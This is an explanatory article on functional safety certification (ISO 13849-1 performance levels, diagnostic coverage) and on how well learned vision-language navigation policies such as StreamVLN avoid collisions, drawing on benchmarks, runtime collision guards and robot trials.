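# Can end-to-end learned robot controllers meet functional safety requirements?

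## What does functional safety certification ask of a robot?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly, including when components fail. Unlike a fence, a light curtain in front of a press protects people only if the sensor, the logic and the switch that cuts the power all work when someone reaches in. Functional safety engineering covers how often such a chain of components may fail and what the machine does when it fails. Most machine builders work to ISO 13849-1. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its fourth edition in April 2023. IEC 62061 has a similar scope and is the machinery branch of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

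These standards were developed around relays, valves and conventionally written programs. Some robots now run on learned policies, which are neural networks trained to map sensor input to actions. An end-to-end policy does this without hand-designed modules in between, and may turn camera images and a written instruction directly into motion. Such networks were not designed to produce the evidence that a certifier looks for. How much this matters depends on what the network does, because certification does not cover everything a robot does.

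### Driving and stopping

A warehouse robot has to find its way to a loading dock and stop when a person steps in front of it. Stopping for the person is a safety function, meaning a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. A safety function needs a Performance Level (PL), a grade from a to e for how reliably it performs, with e the strictest. Finding the way is an ordinary control function, and if it fails, the pallet arrives late or at the wrong door. It needs no PL, because ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), applies only to the safety-related part of a control system. That part is usually much smaller than the rest, according to Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a handbook on the standard from the research institute of the German accident insurers.

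The Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (2023) announced that the testing body TÜV Rheinland had certified thirteen safety functions on its MiR600 and MiR1350, two wheeled robots for heavy loads. Three concern lifts and shelves that customers can mount on top. The other ten appear below, with their triggers and levels from the company's *MiR600 User Guide* (2023).

| Safety function | What triggers it | PL |
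|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a stop button on the robot or its top module | d |
| System emergency stop | An external device signals an emergency stop | d |
| Safeguard stop | An external device signals a protective stop | d |
| Personnel detection | A laser scanner detects an object in the active protective field | d |
| Field switching | The robot's speed moves into another interval | d |
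| Overspeed | The robot exceeds 2.10 m/s, or its wheel speeds differ by more than 0.37 m/s | c |
| Speed monitor | A wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s while the protective fields are muted | d |
| Locomotion | The robot exceeds 0.1 m/s, and attached equipment needs to know | d |
| Hold-to-run | The robot exceeds 0.1 m/s in manual mode while the hold-to-run device is inactive | c |
| Mode selection | Someone turns the operating-mode key | c |

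The route planner is not on the list. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR600 User Guide* (2021) covers it in the navigation chapter, along with the particle filter that estimates the robot's position by matching laser readings against a map.

Personnel detection is separate. Laser scanners cover a protective field around the robot, and the field grows with the speed that the motor encoders measure. It extends 250 mm at standstill and 2,962 mm ahead of the robot at speeds between 1.7 and 2.1 m/s. When an obstacle wider than about 70 mm enters the field, a safety PLC (a programmable controller built for safety functions) opens the contactors that feed the motors, and spring-applied brakes engage. The robot resumes once the field has been clear for two seconds. The planner is not involved, so a poorly planned route does not affect how promptly the robot stops for a person.

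The safety system and the ordinary software are still connected, though. The robot uses laser readings both to locate itself and to detect people, and a mission program can mute the protective fields so that the robot can dock at a charging station. While the fields are muted, the speed monitor limits the robot to 0.3 m/s, and the manufacturer tells the site operator to mark the area as a hazard zone and keep people out. Hauke and colleagues accept that complete separation is not always sensible, but they require clearly defined interfaces and priority for safety signals. Ordinary software must never overwrite a safety variable, and a designer may not use an OR link to release a dangerous movement, since either input could then release it alone.

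Replacing the MiR600's planner with a learned policy would leave the safety functions unchanged, as long as the policy kept to the speeds and loads for which the manufacturer sized the protective fields and could not freely mute those fields.

### What counts as a stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A Category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators. In a Category 1 stop, the controller brings the machine to a halt under power and then removes the power. In a Category 2 stop, the controller also halts the machine but leaves the power on.

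When the MiR600 detects a person it makes a Category 0 stop. So do most of the other functions in the table. This takes the robot to its safe state, the condition a machine must reach after a fault or a stop demand, which for most machines is standstill with the power removed. The great convenience of such a state, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out, is that it persists without energy or computation. A dead battery or a crashed computer cannot undo it. (A walking robot that falls over when it loses power is a different matter.)

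The MiR600 also has an "operational stop", which it enters when a user pauses a mission. The motors still have power, and the safety PLC does not monitor the state. The robot looks equally still in both kinds of stop, but an operational stop does not make it safe to reach under the robot.

### Which level, and what the level means

Under ISO 13849-1, a designer determines the required performance level (PL) from the risk by answering three questions: whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could still get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The blade can cut off a hand, the operator works at it constantly, and there is hardly any chance of avoiding the harm, so the required level is PL e.

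ISO 13849-1 does not prescribe a performance level (PL) for any particular application (ISO, 2023, Scope). Standards for specific types of machine can, and they then take precedence. These include ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks and ISO 10218 for industrial robots. PL d is the usual level for detecting people around both. Mobile Industrial Robots rates its personnel detection at PL d and says it chose its safety functions to support compliance with ISO 3691-4. In Cristal Standards' *How Effective Implementation Supports Safer Workplaces and more Reliable Robotic Systems* (2026), Andrew Browne, an engineer at the testing company Intertek, also says that robots often fall in the upper part of the scale, because people work close by and the machines carry a lot of energy.

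Each level corresponds to a band of PFHD, the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working, so a fault that only halts the robot unnecessarily does not count. The 2023 edition shortens the abbreviation to PFH and replaces "probability" with "average frequency" in its definition. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from the same German institute, describes this as a change without technical effect. The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) is the corresponding scale in IEC 61508 and IEC 62061.

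| Performance Level | PFHD (dangerous failures per hour) | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

IEC 61508 has a SIL 4 as well, but the machinery standards assume that no machine carries that much risk.

Personnel detection on the MiR600 has a PFHD of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. If 950 of these robots ran around the clock, the function would fail dangerously on about one of them each year. Such a failure can injure someone only if a person walks into that robot's path before the fault is detected. The bands apply to functions that are triggered more than once a year, which includes almost all functions on a mobile robot.

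A performance level (PL) requires more than a low rate of dangerous failures. The MiR600's emergency stop has a PFHD of 4.0 × 10⁻⁸, well inside the band for PL e, but Mobile Industrial Robots rates it PL d. Its overspeed function, at 5.2 × 10⁻⁸, is also in that band but is rated only PL c. The level also depends on the structure of the circuit, its software and the development process.

### What goes into the level

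ISO 13849-1 first sorts circuits by structure into five categories (unrelated to the stop categories), according to what a fault does to them. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the protection. Category B reaches PL b at most. Category 1 reaches PL c because it uses well-tried components with a long record or a proven design. Microprocessors and programmable controllers do not qualify as well-tried, however long they have been on the market. Hauke and colleagues explain that these devices can fail in many ways, some unpredictable, and that designers should not treat them as black boxes with simple, defined failure behaviour.

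Category 2 adds equipment that tests the channel. The tests must run at least a hundred times as often as the safety function is triggered, or at the moment it is triggered and fast enough to prevent the hazard. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which in practice means two channels. Category 4 also requires the circuit to detect a single fault at or before the next time the function is triggered. Where it cannot, the function must still work when undetected faults accumulate. Browne describes Categories 3 and 4 as common in robotics. The MiR600's emergency stop is Category 3. Each button interrupts two signals to the safety PLC, and if the signals differ, the robot goes into a protective stop until someone repairs the circuit.

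The next factor is the reliability of the parts, measured as the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel, in years. MTTFD is a statistical average and guarantees nothing about any one part. If the dangerous failure rate is constant, MTTFD is its inverse. The rates of the parts in a channel add, so three parts with an MTTFD of 60 years each give the channel an MTTFD of 20 years. ISO 13849-1 classifies 3 to 10 years as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high. A channel below 3 years is not acceptable even for PL a. Designers may claim at most 100 years, or 2,500 in Category 4. Hauke and colleagues explain that without the cap, excellent components would count for too much relative to structure and testing, and that MTTFD leaves out design errors altogether.

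Diagnostic coverage (DC) measures how good the tests are. It is the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_{D}}$$

Here λ_D is the rate of a part's dangerous failures, and λ_DD is the rate of those that the diagnostics detect. Coverage below 60 percent earns no credit under the standard. Coverage is low from 60 percent, medium from 90 percent and high from 99 percent. If a channel fails dangerously once in a million hours and the diagnostics catch 90 percent of those failures, one failure goes undetected every ten million hours. At 99 percent, one goes undetected every hundred million hours. Category 4 requires only 99 percent because, as DGUV notes, an analysis cannot always class every conceivable failure as detectable.

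The full method for working out the fraction is a failure mode and effects analysis. An engineer lists the ways each component can fail, decides which are dangerous, estimates how often each occurs and checks which ones the diagnostics would reveal. The standard also has a shortcut, a catalogue of common test measures with a DC estimate of 0, 60, 90 or 99 percent for each. For example, comparing two input signals without actively testing them may be rated at 99 percent if the signals change at least once a month, but is rated at 0 percent if they change less than once a year. Detecting a fault protects people only if the machine can then be made safe. If a test finds a welded contactor, for instance, there must be another way to cut the power.

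Redundant channels help little if a single cause, such as a voltage spike, dirt or vibration, disables them together. This is called a common-cause failure, and ISO 13849-1 addresses it with a scored checklist for Categories 2, 3 and 4. Designers earn points for measures such as separating the wiring, using different technologies in the two channels and protecting against overvoltage, and they need 65 points to pass. The checklist is rather coarse compared with the calculations around it, because designs with 65 and 90 points both get the same pass.

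Designers can choose how to turn these inputs into a rate. The standard includes a simplified chart and also allows fault trees, Petri nets and Markov models. ISO has since published a separate technical report on the Markov method, *Safety of machinery* (2026).

### A worked example

Safety functions usually run through a chain of subsystems, each with its own PFHD, and the frequencies add:

$$PFH_{D} = PFH_{D,1} + PFH_{D,2} + \dots + PFH_{D,N}$$

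Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, reproduce the figures from a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. The stop button and its two signal lines handle detection, with a rate of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. The safety controller handles evaluation, and its rate of 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ is the sum of 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. A pair of contactors, either of which can cut the power, handles reaction in a Category 0 stop, with a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The button and the contactors are both Category 4 with at least 99 percent diagnostic coverage.

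The total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in 15,500 years of continuous operation. This is below the lower limit of the PL e range, but PL e is the highest level, so the chain is PL e. The controller accounts for about two thirds of the total.

Ding and colleagues also give the result under IEC 62061. The controller's figure is the same as under ISO 13849-1, but the button's falls to 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the contactors' rises to 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times its previous value. The total is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, and most of it comes from the contactors. The two accepted methods identify different parts of the same hardware as the weakest, but they give the same grade, SIL 3 or PL e. The arithmetic is precise enough to place a design in a band, but probably not much more precise than that.

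Apart from the limit set by the sum, a chain can never have a higher PL than its lowest-rated subsystem, because good software and disciplined design in one subsystem do not make up for their absence in another. Adding subsystems can also lower the PL. Where the individual PFHD values are unknown, ISO 13849-1 lets a designer count subsystems instead. Three PL e subsystems in series still make PL e, but four make PL d. Every subsystem still needs a PFHD or a PL. If the contactors in the Siemens chain were replaced by a component for which nobody could state either, the chain as a whole would have no rating, however good the figures for the button and the controller.

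### Failures with a rate and failures without one

These calculations cover only random hardware failures, such as a contact welding shut or a transistor burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of units is steady enough to estimate. Systematic failures are built in through the specification, the design, the software or (for a neural network) the training, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the machine removes them. Hauke and colleagues question the value of even the best failure figures if the designers have overlooked something basic.

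In one purely mechanical example, a hydraulic valve that sits in one position for a long time collects fine dirt in its sealing gap and may then stick when the safety function needs it. The remedy is to design in a return spring with force to spare and a routine that switches the valve about every eight hours, even if nothing has called for it.

Conventional software has only systematic failures because code does not wear out. ISO 13849-1 therefore assigns it no failure rate and instead controls how people write it. Each stage of development, from the specification to the code, has a matching review or test, and more measures become mandatory as the required PL rises. The 2023 edition adds a functional safety plan, which assigns responsibility for each activity from the specification to later modifications. Some measures also work during operation. Hauke and colleagues say that one of these,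 diversity, has a large benefit in practice. It uses two channels of different design, which are less likely to contain the same mistake.

Modifying a robot can invalidate its safety ratings. The MiR600's ratings hold for one configuration of its laser scanners. Mobile Industrial Robots warns that if an integrator edits that configuration, the published PL and PFHD no longer apply and the integrator must determine them again. A checksum shows whether anyone has changed the configuration file. Editing the file doesn't affect the reliability of the scanner's electronics, but a badly drawn protective field leaves the same patch of floor uncovered every time, and component statistics would not reveal that.

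A learned policy can fail in both ways. Its processor ages like other electronics, and the manufacturer can estimate its failure rate. The network can also fail to recognise a kneeling person while the hardware is working correctly, and every robot with the same weights will repeat that error under the same conditions. PFHD does not count such errors, so protection against them depends on how people specified, trained and checked the network. The software chapter of ISO 13849-1 was written for conventional code and contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

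## How do vision-language navigation policies work, and how often do they hit things?

In vision-language navigation (VLN), a robot follows a natural-language instruction, such as "go down the corridor, turn left after the printer and stop at the glass door". A neural network, called the policy, computes each movement from camera images. If such a policy replaced the MiR600's route planner, how often the laser scanners had to stop the robot would depend on how often the policy steered it toward obstacles. Without the scanners, only the policy would keep the robot away from people, so it would be performing a safety function.

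### From image to movement

In *StreamVLN*, Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) turned a seven-billion-parameter video language model into a navigation policy. Later studies ran the policy on other robots and in other simulator settings, providing measurements of its timing and collisions.

The robot and model interact as in a dialogue. At each turn, the robot's software sends the newest image, and the model replies with the next few actions. A vision encoder first divides the image into patches and converts them into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. The instruction is converted into tokens too. The model therefore receives one long sequence: the instruction, the first image, the first actions, the second image, the second actions and so on.

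That sequence would soon grow too long to handle. StreamVLN keeps the intermediate results of only the most recent turns, up to eight, so the model doesn't have to process those images again. It represents everything earlier with eight sampled frames of 196 tokens each. An optional pruning step uses depth measurements to find patches from different frames that show the same spot in the room, and keeps only the newest patch.

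The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. Four of the tokens stand for actions: move forward, turn left, turn right and stop. The model selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats this until it has a plan of up to four actions. StreamVLN then executes the whole plan before it processes another image, as Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLN-Flash*.

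Wei and colleagues trained the model mostly by imitation. It first learned to reproduce expert routes through digital scans of real buildings. They then let it navigate by itself in the simulator while a shortest-path program supplied the right actions from wherever it ended up, and trained it on those corrections as well. Some newer policies add reinforcement learning. *GlanceNav* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that depends only on where the robot stops. The reward is zero outside the success radius and, within it, rises the closer the robot stops to the goal, so scraping along a wall on the way does not itself lower the reward.

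For physical tests, Wei and colleagues used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with an Intel RealSense D455 camera. The camera measures depth as well as colour, but the policy needs only the colour image. The robot streams images to a workstation with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which runs the model and sends back actions. Computing four actions takes 0.27 seconds on average, and communication adds 0.2 seconds indoors and 1.0 second outdoors. In Xie and colleagues' Go2 tests, a small onboard computer sent the resulting velocity and stop commands to the robot.

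Carrying out a plan takes the robot much longer than computing it. *LiveVLN* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) timed StreamVLN on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. After each plan ran out, the robot stood still for 0.96 seconds on average, mostly waiting for the model, and then took 4.56 seconds to carry out the next four actions. A new image therefore affected its motion only about every five and a half seconds. If someone steps into the robot's way just after the camera takes a picture, the policy has no information about them until the plan is finished. The basic forward step in the standard training routes is 25 cm (*MEMVLN*; Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), so a robot using that step can cover a metre in four actions based on one image.

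Processing images more often made StreamVLN slightly worse at its task. In Xie and colleagues' tests on R2R-CE, a standard set of simulated indoor routes with written instructions, the policy succeeded on 56.9 percent of routes when it planned up to four actions per image and on 54.3 percent when it planned up to two. Their own decoder varies the length of the plan, cutting it short when the best plan scores only slightly higher than the second best, but it still averaged 3.8 actions per image. LiveVLN lets the robot continue with two committed actions while the model processes the next image. This cut the waiting time from 7.3 to 1.6 seconds per run, but the committed actions last about 2.3 seconds, and the new image cannot change them.

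Two newer policies are smaller and process a new image before every action, which takes more computing time per action than StreamVLN's plans of four:

| Policy | Model size | Input | Computer | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamVLN | 7 billion parameters | One colour camera | RTX 4090 | 0.27 s for four actions |
| MEMVLN | 4 billion, plus a 1-billion geometry encoder | One colour camera | RTX 4090 | 0.69 s per action |
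| GlanceNav | 4 billion | One colour camera | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.10 s per action |

An action in MEMVLN can combine up to three basic steps. GlanceNav succeeds on 71.9 percent of the R2R-CE routes, compared with 56.4 percent for the published StreamVLN model.

None of these models controls a robot's legs directly. In the MEMVLN tests, the policy could make about 1.45 decisions a second, and a conventional control loop, set to run at about 30 Hz, sent commands to the G1's own software. A loop of this kind corrects differences between the commanded and actual movement, but by itself it does not stop the robot from following a command to walk into a table.

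### Policies that choose a place to go

StreamVLN outputs basic movements. Other policies output a waypoint, which is a destination a short distance away, and a separate controller moves the robot there. ETPNav, for example, scores several candidate waypoints on a graph of the places around the robot, and a controller converts the highest-scoring one into turns and forward steps.

A related design, the dual-system policy, divides the work between a slow model and a fast one. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) formally describes this design, in which a large vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller planner combines its output with the current image to produce the motion command. The planner can respond quickly to new images, but the large model's guidance is always somewhat out of date because it is based on the image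 that model had when it started computing.

Conventional software can check a waypoint. For example, a hand-written controller with a laser map could reject a destination on the far side of a table. With StreamVLN, the first thing available to check is the movement itself. The separate controller can also be another neural network, as in the dual-system policy DualVLN.

### Successful runs with collisions

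*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that records contact alongside the usual scores. The paper tested six published policies on all 1,839 R2R-CE routes through buildings the policies had not seen in training. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020, ETPNav and ETP-R1 are waypoint planners, and StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are learned policies built on vision-language models.

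The simulator, Habitat, does not model physical impacts on the robot. It uses a map of the floor area where a cylinder the size of the robot can stand, and keeps the robot inside that area. If a forward step would end outside the area, the sliding setting, which is common in published work, moves the endpoint back inside, so the robot glides along the wall. The blocking setting rejects the step, and the robot stays roughly where it was.

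Pham and colleagues count a collision step whenever the simulator shortens a movement that the policy commanded:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|p'_t - p_t\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p^{*}_t - p_t\|^2\,\right]$$

Here p is the robot's position before the step, p* is the position the command should have produced, and p′ is the position the simulator allowed. The small constant prevents rounding errors from counting as collisions. A run succeeds if the policy issues a stop within 500 actions and within 3 m of the goal, measured along the walkable route.

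| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

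With sliding enabled, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of successful runs included contact. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successful runs with contact, and five years of progress in navigation had not reduced contact in successful runs. StreamVLN reached the goal without touching anything in only about a third of all its runs. The median first contact came 32 to 46 percent of the way through the run, so contact was not limited to the final approach. ETP-R1 averaged five collision steps per successful run with contact, and on the longer routes of a second benchmark, RxR-CE, 79 percent of its successes included contact.

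Success scores don't reflect collisions because they depend on where the robot stops. The other usual measures compare the length and shape of its path with a reference route, and a robot that brushes against door frames can still score well on them. The sliding setting also removes the practical penalty for hitting something. When Pham and colleagues switched to blocking, success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and StreamVLN lost half its successes. Among runs that had succeeded under sliding, 44 to 91 percent of those with contact failed under blocking, compared with 11 to 42 percent of those without contact.

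This also explains why the share of successes with contact falls for most policies under blocking. Many runs with contact got stuck and no longer counted as successes, so the drop does not mean the policies had become more careful. StreamVLN averaged about 200 collision steps per run, mostly from pressing repeatedly against the same obstacle.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found nearly the same drop in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, where StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.1 percent with sliding to 30.3 percent without it. They caution that the difference does not isolate the effect of any single collision, because a blocked step also changes every image that follows. But it does show how much a published success rate can depend on a simulator setting. Only three of the papers with standard results that Pham and colleagues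 surveyed stated which setting they used.

Some software infers a collision when the robot fails to move. This works badly when the simulator lets the robot slide along obstacles, because the robot usually keeps moving after contact. The method detected no collisions in 78 to 88 percent of the runs with contact. For ETP-R1, it would have found contact in 6.4 percent of successful runs, while the simulator's own record showed contact in 41.7 percent.

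### What gives warning of a collision

If a policy's outputs changed before a collision, a monitor could detect the change and intervene. Pham and colleagues tested for such changes under blocking. They recorded several signals at each decision and checked whether a collision occurred within the next three movements.

They measured each signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen decision just before a collision than for a randomly chosen decision that did not come just before one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the signal tends to be lower before a collision, which is still informative if the relationship is consistent.

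On R2R-CE, the policies' outputs did not consistently predict collisions. Pham and colleagues tested the spread of the scores across possible actions, the margin between the top two scores, and the probability of stopping. The AUROC ranged from 0.301 to 0.673, and both the strength and direction of the relationship varied between policies. For StreamVLN, the margin had an AUROC of 0.518, so it was nearly the same before a collision as at other times. Xie and colleagues' decoder shortens plans based on a similar margin, so it is probably poor at anticipating contact. The policies' internal activations may hold better information, but Pham and colleagues tested only the scores.

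Signals from outside the policy did better. The clearance ahead, calculated from depth images, had an AUROC of 0.759 to 0.832 on R2R-CE. The robot's movement history scored 0.862 to 0.981. That signal records whether an earlier forward step from almost the same position and heading failed to move the robot.

The history score should be read with care because once a wall has blocked a step, the same step nearly always fails again. Policies that press against a wall for dozens of steps therefore supply many easy cases. History cannot be used to predict the first contact at a new position, which is the contact that matters for protecting a person. When Pham and colleagues included only positions where the robot had not yet been stuck, depth still scored 0.714 to 0.851, while the policy's outputs fell to between 0.478 and 0.645.

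In the same study, a monitor could rarely choose the policy's second-best option when the best one looked dangerous, because only 0.4 to 4.0 percent of risky decisions had a safe alternative that scored within ten points of the chosen action.

### A guard against forward steps

The third experiment put these signals to use in a collision guard, a small program between the policy and the simulated robot. This is a simple case of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks an unverified controller during operation and overrides it when necessary. The guard does not change the policy or read its scores. It lets turns and stops through and checks every forward step in two ways:

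- It vetoes the step if an earlier one from the same position and heading moved the robot less than 1 cm.
- It vetoes the step if depth images show that the robot would end up less than 5 cm from an obstacle.

After a veto, the guard executes a stop if the policy had already planned one. Otherwise it looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees to either side, that leads to a clear path two steps long. It makes the turn, tries one step forward and returns control to the policy. If no direction is clear, it turns towards the most open space without stepping forward.

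Pham and colleagues tested it on five of the policies. These are the results on R2R-CE under blocking, without the guard and then with it:

| Policy | Success | Success without contact | Collision steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 |
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 |
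| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 |

The guard removed 62 to 98 percent of collision steps and raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, while selecting at most about a fifth of the movements. Most of the extra successes came from freeing robots that would otherwise have stayed stuck. Under sliding, where robots seldom get stuck, the success rate hardly changed, but the share of runs that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

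The figures in the table imply that 27 to 56 percent of the guarded successes still included a collision, depending on the policy. Separate collisions became more frequent for three of the five policies, because the guard broke one long press against a wall into several short bumps. About half of the remaining collision steps, or slightly more, happened during the guard's own escape moves, when the robot hit a boundary that the depth images had not shown. Nearly all the others were forward steps that the depth check had allowed.

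Better perception would help more than a better escape routine. When Pham and colleagues replaced the guard's two checks with the simulator's own map, ETP-R1 succeeded without contact in 61.3 percent of runs, up from 39.2 percent with the ordinary guard. With only the movement-history check, ETP-R1 succeeded as often as with the full guard but made no more contact-free runs than with no guard, so the depth check accounted for all of the full guard's improvement in contact-free runs.

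After three depth vetoes in a row, or twelve in one run, the guard permits steps that the depth check flags, so that a false alarm cannot trap the robot. Pham and colleagues call it "a heuristic runtime guard, not a formal collision-avoidance guarantee", and they have not tested it on a physical robot. The guard needs depth images from all around the robot, which the simulator supplied through a ring of twelve cameras. The robots in the StreamVLN and MEMVLN trials had only one camera, facing forward, so a door frame leaves its view before the robot has passed it.

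The 5 cm margin is also only a fifth of the MiR600's 25 cm protective field at standstill. The simulated robot can stop instantly after any step, so unlike a real machine, it needs no braking distance.

### Contact on physical robots

Robot trials of VLN policies often report success and timing but not contact. StreamVLN reached the goal in 49 of 60 runs on a Go2 in Xie and colleagues' tests, and in 15 of 40 runs on a G1 in the LiveVLN tests. Neither count measures whether the robot touched anything on the way.

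He et al. did record contact in their tests on a Go2 robot. They compared DualVLN with VeSTA, their retrained version of it. VeSTA was trained on collisions from the blocking simulator and has a second network that scores candidate paths for risk. Both policies used only colour images. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without physical contact.

| Setting | DualVLN | VeSTA |
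|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Single bedroom | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Room to room | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Total | 33 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

VeSTA did better in every setting, but the trial was too small to establish the size of the gain. The 95 percent interval for the overall difference runs from 4 points worse to 31 points better. The measure also combines two kinds of failure, so DualVLN's 27 unsuccessful runs may include some where the robot got lost without hitting anything.

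In simulation on R2R-CE under blocking, retraining cut the proportion of steps with contact from 34.0 to 12.7 percent, but the proportion of runs with no contact also fell, from 66.6 to 57.6 percent. VeSTA largely eliminated prolonged contact with walls but introduced minor contacts in runs that had previously been clean. That is a good trade-off for a robot that has to finish its route, but less clearly so for one that must never touch a person.

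The MEMVLN trials counted contact separately from success. Wang and colleagues ran the policy on a G1 in one indoor scene, repeating each of six instructions five times. The robot reached the goal in 12 of the 30 runs and made contact in 14, or 46.7 percent. The baseline model, which lacked MEMVLN's memory and geometry components, made contact in 17 of 30. If the runs were independent, the true contact rate would probably lie between about 30 and 64 percent, but the uncertainty is greater because the runs repeated six instructions in one scene.

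Wang and colleagues then trained the policy further on 24 demonstrations from the same scene, in which people corrected the robot's mistakes. Successes rose from 12 to 14, but contacts stayed at 14. For one instruction, contact fell from three runs in five to none, and for another it rose from one in five to four. Better navigation did not reduce contact here, much as in the VLN-SAFE comparison of six policies.

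All these figures measure how often contact happened, but not how hard it was. VLN-SAFE records only that the simulator shortened a movement, not the force, speed or damage, so brushing a curtain would count the same as hitting someone's knee. The G1 trials likewise record only whether a run involved contact. Under ISO 13849-1, a designer first considers whether an injury would be irreversible, which can't be determined from a contact count. The figures are also proportions of runs, whereas a Performance Level requires a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

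Most of this evidence also comes from tests without people. The obstacles in VLN-SAFE are fixed, and He and colleagues kept people out of the area where the Go2 was moving. Some simulators, such as HA-VLN and AdaVLN, include moving humans. A person walking at 1 m/s covers more than four metres while StreamVLN's G1 carries out a single plan, so the camera image behind the plan can be out of date before the robot finishes it.

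## Can diagnostic coverage be established for a learned policy?

Diagnostic coverage (DC), the share of a part's dangerous failures that its tests detect, is easy to picture for a contactor. It is harder to picture for a learned policy, because the policy's dangerous failures include both random hardware faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, and systematic errors, such as mistaking a glass door for an open passage. Engineers can estimate how often bits flip and have standard ways to detect it, but DC was not defined with systematic errors in mind.

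### Faults in the computer

Conventional safety computers rely mainly on three measures. Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data, and the usual scheme corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. Lockstep processors run the same program while a comparator checks that their outputs match. A watchdog is a timer that stops the machine if the program fails to reset it in time. These measures do not depend on what the program computes, so they can protect a neural network too, and some AI computers designed for safety include them. An engineer can treat every flipped bit as dangerous without having to know which of seven billion weights matter.

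*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from the automation company Omron, disputes that comparison works for AI. Two fault-free copies of a stochastic system can give different outputs for the same input, so a mismatch does not prove a fault. This is a problem for policies that refine random noise into an action, but the designer can give both copies the same noise. A policy that always selects the most probable token doesn't need this step, provided that both processors do the arithmetic identically. Comparison cannot reveal an error that both copies share, as in the glass door example.

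Watchdogs probably help less, because they detect a chip that hangs but not one that produces wrong results. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a neural-network chip for satellites and tests it by simulating one random fault at a time in its logic gates. Without protection, 6.5 to 7.6 percent of the faults produced an incorrect result, and most had no effect. Among faults in the chip's controller that had a visible effect, most produced wrong results and few made the chip hang. With redundant logic and ECC, the remaining failures came from faults in the voting circuits or the ECC logic itself.

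*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) reports the closest published figure to a diagnostic coverage for such hardware. A systolic array is the grid of multipliers that does most of a network's arithmetic. The self-test feeds four test inputs through the array, using whatever weights are loaded at the time. After the first layer of ResNet50, an image-recognition network, the test covered 88.7 percent of the simulated faults, which would count as low coverage under ISO 13849-1. Coverage rose quickly over the next two layers, but it cannot reach 100 percent because the weights do not exercise every gate.

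This percentage still isn't quite a DC, because it counts every gate fault equally, whereas DC weights each failure by its rate and leaves out the harmless ones. The chip's DC may be higher than this percentage, since a gate that the current weights never exercise cannot corrupt the current result.

### Random flips and chosen flips

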